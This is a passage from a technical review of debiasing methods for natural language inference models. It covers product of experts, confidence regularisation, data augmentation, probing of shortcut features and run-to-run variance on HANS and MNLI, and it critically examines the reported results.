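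DRiFt with a hypothesis-only bias model has the best lexical overlap scores in the table, which is odd because a model that never sees the premise can't detect overlap between the sentences. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model in a product of experts, HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below standard training. BERT's HANS score varies a good deal between runs, and He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes with DRiFt but only four with standard training. Either the variation or the extra training could account for part of DRiFt's improvement, independently of removing overlap.

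If debiasing against one shortcut doesn't help with another, a researcher has to identify each one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues addressed two shortcuts together by multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of two bias-only models, one for word overlap and one for clues in the hypothesis. HANS accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.0%, and accuracy on the hard mismatched MNLI examples rose from 77.6% to 78.6%. When they used the focal loss instead, averaging the two bias-only predictions, these accuracies were 69.1% and 78.4% respectively. Clean accuracy barely changed with either method.

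### Why clean accuracy falls

Some of the drop in clean accuracy comes from losing correct guesses that the model made using word overlap. But debiasing also removes useful training signal, because an example whose label a shortcut predicts can still help the model learn the task.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) quotes an MNLI pair with the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". Six of the hypothesis's seven words also appear in the premise, so a bias-only model would probably predict entailment with confidence, and reweighting or a product of experts would then reduce the example's influence. But the main model can also learn from the pair that a collection contains the things that are in it. Reducing the pair's influence gives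 the model less training on that relation, as if part of the training set had been removed.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, investigated why a product of experts trained against word overlap lost accuracy on MNLI. Most of the loss came from examples that the bias-only model predicted well. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored BERT's original MNLI accuracy, but also its poor performance on HANS. The main model had learned too little from those examples to handle them on its own.

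Weaker models lose more accuracy with DRiFt on MNLI, as they do on SNLI. When DRiFt uses hand-chosen features, BERT loses 2.8 points on MNLI, ESIM 9.2 and decomposable attention 13.4. The focal loss shows the same pattern on SNLI, where BERT loses 1.0 point on the ordinary test set and gains 2.5 on the hard subset, while InferSent loses 10.7 and gains 4.1. BERT's pretraining probably lets it learn the same inference from fewer examples.

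### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues wanted every example to keep teaching the main model something. Their method, confidence regularisation, changes the answer that the model should give instead of the weight of the example. They later used it as one of the losses in their automatic method. It has five steps:

1. Train a BERT model, the teacher, on MNLI in the standard way.
2. Train a bias-only model on the overlap features.
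3. For each training example, take the probability β that the bias-only model gives to the true label.
4. Soften the teacher's prediction for that example, more strongly the larger β is.
5. Train a fresh BERT, the main model, to match the softened predictions.

Training a model on the predictions of an identical one is known as self-distillation, and step 4 is the new part. If the teacher gives label j a probability t_j, the softened target is

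s_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β).

At β = 0 the target is the teacher's own prediction, and at β = 1 all three labels are equally likely. In between, the method multiplies the log odds between any two labels by 1 − β. The table shows the target when the teacher predicts probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Bias weight β | Softened target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87, 0.10, 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 |
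| 0.8 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

When β is below 1, the order of the labels does not change. The main model still learns that entailment is the most likely label for the El Grecos pair, but with less confidence. When a pair's words overlap but its meaning does not support entailment, the evidence from meaning is then more likely to outweigh the overlap.

The Indicator code can be used to estimate how much of the shortcut remains. Suppose the teacher always gives the true label a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05. On the 80% of examples where the code names the true label, β is 0.8 and the target for that label is 0.47. On the rest, β is 0.1 and the target for the named label is 0.06. A main model that saw only the code would therefore learn to give the named label 0.39, the average of these targets, compared with 0.80 in standard training and 0.33 if it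 ignored the code. With a teacher that gives the true label 0.98, the average is 0.45. An overconfident teacher therefore weakens the method, and a model can easily be overconfident on its own training examples. Utama and colleagues tested only natural shortcuts, so no experiment backs these figures.

They also tested each ingredient separately on MNLI and HANS. One version used self-distillation without softening. Another used ordinary labels and weighted each example by the softened probability of the true label.

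| Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without softening | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Weighting by the softened probability | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 |

The full method gained 8 points on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. The same paper's product of experts did equally well on HANS, at 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Much of the loss under a product of experts is therefore avoidable, at least for this shortcut. However, 3.3 of the 8 points came from self-distillation alone, which uses no information about overlap. As with reweighting, the gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on subsequences and from 57.9% to 67.2% on constituents, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on lexical overlap.

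Utama and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 10 points.

| Training method | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
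|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Confidence regularisation has the lowest error, but softer targets would make any overconfident model less confident, even one that still used a shortcut. The HANS results are better evidence, because on subsequence pairs that are not entailments, the debiased model was less confident overall and its more confident predictions were more often right.

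Debiasing against hypothesis clues still traded clean accuracy for accuracy on hard examples. On hard matched MNLI examples, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3%, while learned-mixin reached 79.2% and a product of experts 79.8%. Clean accuracy on the matched test set fell by 0.5 points with confidence regularisation, 5.1 with learned-mixin and 1.8 with the product of experts. On fact verification, confidence regularisation slightly improved ordinary accuracy, from 85.8% to 86.4%, and raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 57.9% to 60.5%. A product of experts did better on FEVER-Symmetric, at 61.7%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.3%.

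### When almost nothing changes

The weighting method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points. It gives each example a weight of about 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its predicted label. Confidence can't fall below one third, so the largest weight is only about five times the smallest. The evidence for debiasing is a drop in the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model, from 49.9% to 45.0%.

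An accurate model has to agree with a hypothesis-only model fairly often, because both are sometimes right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the reported agreement. Two models that are right on 89.1% and 57.7% of the same examples must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the reported agreement. At 45.8%, the two models would agree on about 44% of examples if their mistakes were unrelated. The model with standard training is 6 points above that level, and the debiased model is about 1 point above it.

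The apparently large reduction in agreement doesn't show that the main model stopped relying on clues in the hypothesis, because the hypothesis-only model, with 45.8% accuracy, missed most of them. Other hypothesis-only models reach 67% to 70% on SNLI, so the main model could agree less with this one and still use the clues this one missed. The drop in agreement means that at least about 470 of the 9,824 test predictions changed, but the number of correct answers fell by about 20, so the new model made at least as many new mistakes as it avoided. The paper reports no score on SNLI's hard subset, where dropping the clues should help. It reports a gain from 78.9% to 82.7% on examples with negation and overlapping words, but with only 150 examples, that is a difference of about six answers.

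The choice of 1.5 as the exponent is also unsupported, because the graph comparing different values shows simulated results. The weights listed for typical examples don't fit the formula. They differ by a factor of ten between confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, but the formula gives a factor of less than four. On this evidence, the method changed some predictions with almost no loss in clean accuracy, but we can't tell whether the model does more inference than before.

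### Too few examples without the shortcut

Confidence regularisation lost accuracy on the Quora question pairs, a paraphrase-recognition task. Utama and colleagues' overlap model could solve almost 80% of the training examples. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform and gave the main model little to learn from.

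PAWS, the test set of question pairs with nearly the same words, exposes this shortcut.

| Training method | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

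Confidence regularisation lost 3.4 points on ordinary paraphrases and still got four out of five of the misleading PAWS pairs wrong. Its average accuracy over the two PAWS classes rose only from 53.4% to 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two methods reached about 60.5% but lost much more on paraphrases.

Utama and colleagues improved the results by adding 2,500 PAWS pairs, less than 1% of the training data, to the Quora training set. They tested on the remaining 10,000 pairs, where standard training now scored 71.6% and confidence regularisation 77.1%. A product of experts got 93% of the non-paraphrases right, but its accuracy on paraphrases fell sharply. Combining debiasing with new examples gave the best results here.

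### Adding examples that break the rule

Min and colleagues trained BERT on new examples, without any debiasing loss, to find out why it fails on HANS. Either BERT never learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, or it did but MNLI doesn't train it to use that grammar. In the second case, a few examples of one construction should be enough to correct this, and should help with other constructions too.

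Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI as the new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI, all labelled as non-entailment. Some labels were wrong, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer, and some sentences were nonsense. Neither problem lowered accuracy on MNLI, which stayed at 84%.

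| Part of HANS | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

With 405 new pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every subject–object swap in HANS right. It also improved on constructions that the new pairs didn't contain. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on misleading relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, and on misleading prepositional phrases from 41% to 89%. These results suggest that BERT had already learned the grammar but needed training examples that required it. Accuracy on passives, however, reached only 13%, and adding passive sentences to the training data helped even less. Training on MNLI pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the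 new examples have to show how word order affects meaning.

Adding the pairs lowered accuracy on lexical overlap pairs that are entailments from 96% to 77%, a drop that MNLI accuracy doesn't reflect. But average accuracy across entailments and non-entailments with lexical overlap rose from 62% to 75%, so BERT did become better at telling them apart. The debiasing losses, reweighting and confidence regularisation, helped with subsequences and constituents but hardly at all with lexical overlap, whereas subject–object swaps helped mostly with lexical overlap. Combining a debiasing loss with the swaps might therefore bring larger gains than either alone.

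(An appendix table in which Min and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones needs care. It lists DRiFt's F1 scores as accuracies and puts the results for example reweighting under the name of learned-mixin with the entropy penalty.)

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, had less success with added data. They used recurrent networks and studied both word overlap and contradiction words such as "not". In one experiment they repeated MNLI examples that already broke the pattern, and in another they made new ones by attaching a meaningless phrase, such as "and false is not true", to existing hypotheses. The table shows results for contradiction words on two test sets where those words mislead, one of natural MNLI pairs and one of pairs with an attached phrase.

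| Added examples | Natural pairs | Pairs with an attached phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| 500 repeated | 46.3% | 40.2% |
| 50,000 repeated | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| 500 with an attached phrase | 45.7% | 65.8% |
| 50,000 with an attached phrase | 47.1% | 68.4% |

Training on 500 examples taught the network to ignore the attached phrase, but this did not help with natural sentences because what it had learned applied only to the template. Repeating old examples helped only slightly, probably because it added no new sentences. Swapping subjects and objects did create new sentences, which BERT's pretraining had prepared it to learn from.

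Zhou and Bansal then changed the model. They trained a second network that ignores word order, and made the main network learn what the second one couldn't express. Let A be the outputs of the two networks combined and G the outputs of the order-blind network alone. Training uses

(I − G (GᵀG)⁻¹ Gᵀ) A,

where I is the identity matrix. This is what remains of A after a linear regression on G. On natural pairs that mislead, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% for contradiction words and from 59.4% to 69.3% for overlap, with a loss of 1.4 points on MNLI. But accuracy on the full balanced test set for overlap, which includes pairs where overlap gives the right answer, fell from 76.3% to 75.1%. For overlap, then, the network mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, much as reweighted BERT did on HANS.

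### Generating a new training set

A larger repair is to replace the dataset. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to write labelled pairs in the style of SNLI and MNLI, then removed pairs that contributed to shortcuts. They detected shortcuts with z-statistics, which measure how far a feature's link to a label exceeds chance. For example, if a word occurs in 900 hypotheses and is unrelated to the label, about 300 of them should be contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 14. If 400 are contradictions, the z-statistic is about 7, which is far too high to be chance.

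Models trained on the new datasets generalised better than those trained on the originals in every setting that Wu and colleagues tried. Adding a product of experts improved the results further and beat the previous best scores on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI. So the filtered data probably still contained clues that a bias-only model could learn.

Another approach keeps the hypothesis and rewrites the premise. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looks for two-word phrases that occur mostly with one label. A standard score favours common phrases such as "a man" and "there is". An adjusted score gives frequency less influence and picks out "a human" and "is outdoors", which occur with entailment more than 80% of the time. A large language model then receives a pair and a new label, and edits the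 premise as little as possible to make that label correct. The same hypothesis then appears with different labels, so its wording no longer reveals the label. FEVER-Symmetric uses the same idea for testing.

This addresses clues in the hypothesis, but not overlap, which depends on both sentences. The edited premises could also contain patterns typical of the language model that wrote them, which could become new shortcuts. Another problem is that a phrase chosen by its statistics can correlate with a label without the trained model relying on it. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore adds a causal check and discards features that are strongly linked to a label but that the model does not use.

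## Whether a better test score means the shortcut is gone

When a debiased model does better on HANS or on a test with random codes, researchers may conclude that it no longer acts on the shortcut, that it no longer represents the shortcut internally, or that it has learned the task. Any one of these can be true without the others. A model that guesses at random doesn't act on a label code, but it hasn't learned the task. A model can also represent the code in its hidden layers while its output layer gives it no weight.

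### Reading a shortcut out of the representation

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what debiased models represent. From each trained BERT, they took the vector that feeds into the output layer and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from it whether the sentence pair had a certain feature. The features were full word overlap and subsequences, as in HANS, and negation (the hypothesis contained one of 27 words such as "never" or "didn't"). Half the pairs in each probing dataset had the feature, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

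Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a probe can learn a good deal by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to predict words' parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. When they instead gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, a probe still scored 91.9%, although it could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

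They proposed measuring how much effort the probe needs. Suppose Alice knows the right answers, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, an answer to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They have no trained probe at the start, so they train one as they go. Alice sends a first block of answers at full cost, both train a probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible answers and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total cost, or description length, is

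L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(answers in block i + 1), for i from 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. By this measure the real parts of speech cost 96 kilobits and the random tags 515, a far clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

Mendelson and Belinkov report compression, which is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by L. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no answers and the first 20 take one bit each. If the probe then gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, the total is 169 bits and the compression is 5.9. If it gives them a probability of only 0.6 until halfway through and 0.9 after that, the total is 450 bits and the compression is 2.2. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs much more data to get there.

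Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER with a product of experts, the debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation. Some of the bias-only models received features of the known shortcut, while others were either a BERT with 4.4 million parameters or a copy trained on a small sample. The table gives averages over five runs for several of the MNLI models. HANS accuracy covers only the non-entailed pairs in the part of HANS that matches the feature.

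| Bias-only model and loss | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no NLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Overlap features, product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Overlap features, focal loss | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Small sample, confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
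| Small BERT, focal loss | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Small BERT trained jointly, focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Standard training on MNLI already made both features easier to extract than in pretrained BERT, and they were easier still to extract from all eight debiased models. Negation showed the same pattern on all three datasets, most strongly on SNLI, where compression rose from 3.5 to between 4.4 and 5.2. The increase was fairly specific to the shortcuts, since nine general linguistic properties, such as tense, became only slightly easier to extract, if at all.

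The two exceptions on SNLI were confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss. Both made overlap and subsequences harder to extract than standard training did, yet improved HANS accuracy.

Mendelson and Belinkov also argue that the better a method works, the more extractable the shortcut becomes. Their evidence for this is weaker. Compression correlated positively with out-of-distribution gains in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level. In a cleaner test, they varied the strength of a single method by raising the focal loss's exponent γ from 1 to 4, and compression rose for both overlap and subsequences.

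One possible reason is that these losses act only on predictions. They don't reward a model for discarding the shortcut, and sometimes they reward detecting it. The default focal loss, for example, rewards a model for recognising the Indicator code and avoiding the label it names. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the effect of γ and would mean that part of the gain on HANS comes from using the shortcut in reverse.

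### Changing the representation itself

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, responded with a method that acts on the representation. It is a form of contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of some examples closer together and others further apart. For each training example, the method looks for "positives" and "negatives":

- Positives have the same label but come from examples that a bias-only model gets confidently wrong. The method picks the ones least similar to the training example.
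- Negatives have a different label. They include the example that the bias-only model represents most similarly.

With a label code, this would pull a contradiction with a correct code towards a contradiction with a misleading one, and push it away from an entailment that carries the same code. If z_i is the vector for example i, P its positives and N its negatives, the added loss is

L_i = −(1/|P|) · Σ_{j in P} log [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_{k in N} exp(z_i · z_k / τ)].

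The constant τ, set to 0.04, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The total loss is 10% this loss and 90% ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows results on MNLI, where all the debiased models used the same small bias-only model.

| Training method | Overlap, compression | Subsequence, compression | Negation, compression | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
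| Standard training | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2% | 68.3% |

The older methods again raised compression, confirming the earlier finding, while the contrastive method lowered it for all three features. The contrastive method also lowered compression on FEVER and on SNLI, where compression for negation fell from 4.08 to 2.25. It kept its accuracy on ordinary examples.

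The shortcut was still there, though. A probe could detect overlap with 85% accuracy, compared with 89% after standard training. On HANS, the contrastive method beat the product of experts by only one point, which is about how much scores vary between runs. The two methods had opposite effects on how easily overlap could be extracted but scored nearly the same on HANS, so extractability can't be what mainly determines the HANS score.

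### When the classifier ignores what it could use

*UNMASK* shows that a model's behaviour can change while its representation stays the same. It uses deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a model on balanced groups of examples. On the CivilComments dataset, this gave 70.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group, as good as with hand-labelled groups. A probe on the layers below would give the same compression before and after retraining, because the method doesn't change those layers.

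A successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when the main task doesn't need them. To find out whether a feature affects predictions, researchers have to change it. *UNMASK* does this by having a language model edit a sentence pair to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the correct label. A second model checks the edit, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the shortcut falls. Of ten features linked to labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with better pretraining, relied on six. In sentiment classification, the procedure found no feature that the model relied on, and debiasing against the candidate features didn't help.

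A model needs to represent some shortcut features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A label code scores zero on both. The word "not", which He classed as a necessary shortcut in the 2022 talk, has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such necessary features from the representation considerably lowers accuracy. A model has to represent negation to understand it, so high compression for negation words is not evidence of a fault. For an inserted code, high compression would at least be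 evidence that the model represents something it doesn't need.

Extractable information can still be a warning sign. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that the compression of gender information tracked gender bias in models' behaviour, and recommended this measure for comparing models. But it also found that a classification layer trained on balanced data could remove much of the bias in behaviour while the representation stayed biased.

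The other reason is that people often train models again. In experiments with GPT-2 on sentiment and toxicity, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that fine-tuning favours features that are easier to extract. If this also holds for NLI classifiers, a debiased model could quickly start using a highly extractable shortcut again when fine-tuned on new data containing it. One could test this by fine-tuning debiased and ordinary models on such data and comparing how fast the shortcut comes back.

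### Moving to another shortcut

A model can also stop acting on one shortcut without learning the task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets to find out what takes the shortcut's place. Three use pairs of number lists, ten numbers long:

- Greater number: is the first number of the first list larger than that of the second?
- Sum: is the sum of the first five numbers larger in the first list?
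- Factorisation: is the sum of the first five numbers, in either list, divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use sentences. In one, the model must determine whether two words are synonyms or antonyms; in another, whether a statement with "and" and "or" follows from a list of facts; and in the third, which person a pronoun refers to.

Ravichander and colleagues inserted two independent shortcuts into each dataset. The known shortcut is a single token. In the number tasks, it is a 1 somewhere in the lists for one answer and a 2 for the other. The hidden shortcut depends on both inputs. For one answer, the two lists end in the same number, and for the other, their second-to-last numbers match. The bias-only predictions covered only the known shortcut, as if researchers had overlooked the hidden one. The team then trained BERT with example reweighting, a product of experts and confidence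 regularisation.

The measure of reliance was how often a model's answer agreed with the one a shortcut pointed to, on data where the shortcut was independent of the right answer. A model that ignores the shortcut agrees with it 50% of the time. With standard training, agreement with the known shortcut was between 85% and 99%. Reweighting and the product of experts brought it down to between 47% and 50%, so by this test both methods worked almost perfectly.

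In the table, each cell gives agreement with the hidden shortcut, then accuracy on examples with neither shortcut, both in percent.

| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53 / 95 | 59 / 94 | 60 / 94 | 59 / 86 |
| Sum | 61 / 83 | 90 / 80 | 63 / 81 | 56 / 77 |
| Factorisation | 69 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 99 / 50 | 76 / 50 |
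| Synonyms | 75 / 68 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 70 | 83 / 67 |
| Logic | 64 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 75 / 94 | 63 / 99 |
| Pronouns | 73 / 50 | 100 / 51 | 100 / 51 | 65 / 50 |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. In factorisation and pronouns, tasks that BERT never learned, the models came to follow the shortcut almost completely. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but reliance fell in three of the six tasks with confidence regularisation.

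The main model switched because the losses still rewarded it for following the hidden shortcut, which the bias-only model had not learned. Once the token stopped helping, matching numbers were the easiest remaining way to lower the loss.

The usual tests would have missed this. In factorisation, the model's agreement with the known shortcut fell from 98% to 50%, so its accuracy on a reversed test for that shortcut would have risen from about 2% to about 50%, even though it had learned nothing about factors.

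In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden shortcut. Debiasing now helped with the greater-number task, where reweighting raised accuracy on shortcut-free examples from 87% to 96%. Factorisation and pronouns stayed at chance with every method, so removing the only remaining shortcut did not make these tasks learnable. On the sum task, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 85% to 70%. The researchers expected harder tasks to have longer description lengths. The number tasks fit this pattern, but the language tasks don't, as logic and pronouns had almost the same description length (477 and 480) but accuracies of 100% and 50%.

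These are small artificial tasks with only two shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had already seen gains on one test set come with losses on others on ordinary NLI data. They debiased BERT on MNLI against word overlap, clues in the hypothesis and sentence length, and tried every model on the same tests. The table gives the median of three runs, in percent.

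| Training method | HANS | Hard SNLI | Misleading phrases in MNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Overlap, bias product | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Length, reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 80.3 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 54.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 84.0 |
| All three, models combined | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 84.5 |

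Debiasing against overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 5 to 7 points and lowered it by 3 to 4 points on MNLI examples whose hypotheses contain misleading phrases. This pattern is consistent with a shift towards clues in the hypothesis, although Liu and colleagues didn't measure reliance on those clues directly. Debiasing against length raised accuracy on the length test by less than a point and lowered it on HANS by up to 7 points.

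Multiplying the three weights for each example gave the worst HANS score in the table. Training three separately debiased models and combining their predictions worked best. But combining models often helps even without debiasing, and the comparison doesn't include a combination of three ordinary BERTs. Using a better pretrained model helped more than any of these methods. The large version of RoBERTa, with standard training, scored 80.0% on both HANS and hard SNLI.

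### The same training with a different result

Some of these differences may be luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The 100 models performed similarly on ordinary MNLI examples, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93% of labels on average.

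On the HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, they were very different:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
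| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Lexical overlap pairs that are not entailments make up a sixth of HANS. If scores on the other pairs stayed the same, the difference between the luckiest and unluckiest runs on these pairs would change the overall score by about 8 points, which is as large as most gains that debiasing papers report.

Adding runs makes the comparison more precise, but only slowly. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points on these pairs with reasonable confidence would take more than 45 runs of each method. Results on subsequence pairs vary much less, so detecting a gain there takes fewer runs.

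An average score can also hide a split between two kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that models that generalise and models that follow the heuristic lie in separate basins of the loss, regions that training seldom leaves once it settles there. A debiasing method might therefore work mainly by sending more runs into the basin where models generalise, which we could see only by looking at individual scores.

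The pretrained weights are another source of random variation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers took five copies of BERT-large, each pretrained separately, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. How much a model relied on shortcuts depended on both the pretrained copy and the fine-tuning run. Scores on different stress tests were only weakly correlated, except for some pairs of tests aimed at the same weakness, so a run that scores well on one test by chance may not score well on another.

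### What a test set measures

A low score on a special test set may have causes other than the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. On the non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. They point out that HANS requires models to handle constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". However, the MNLI scores could overstate the models' ability, because an overlap of 80% leaves room for an added "not", and a model might get some of these pairs right by using a different shortcut.

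Researchers also test models on a second dataset for the same task, assuming that models that rely on shortcuts will do badly on it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They measured how much ten models trained on SQuAD relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation examples into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated how much less accurate each model was on the second group. They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each dataset.

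They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Test set | Agreement with the ranking by reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution sets were much worse than SQuAD's own validation set for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts. The other three were only slightly better than SQuAD. Even TriviaQA scores correctly ordered only two or three more of the 45 pairs formed by the ten models. T5-Large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy drops by an average of 4.65% where a shortcut fails, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model.

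A model can do well on a new dataset while still using an old shortcut, partly because datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on the other datasets, most relied on SQuAD's shortcuts as much as a model trained on SQuAD did, and those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. But TriviaQA was also the best test set for revealing shortcuts, so a dataset can be useful for testing even if models trained on it learn shortcuts. The researchers did not extend the study to NLI, where they found only three documented shortcuts.

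### What a sound evaluation reports

A sound evaluation of debiasing against an inserted shortcut includes accuracy on all three matched test sets and clean accuracy. If all four accuracies match those of a model trained on random codes, the debiased model ignores the code and has learned as much of the task as that architecture can. If the four are equal to one another but lower than that model's, the debiased model ignores the code but has lost some of its ability to do the task.

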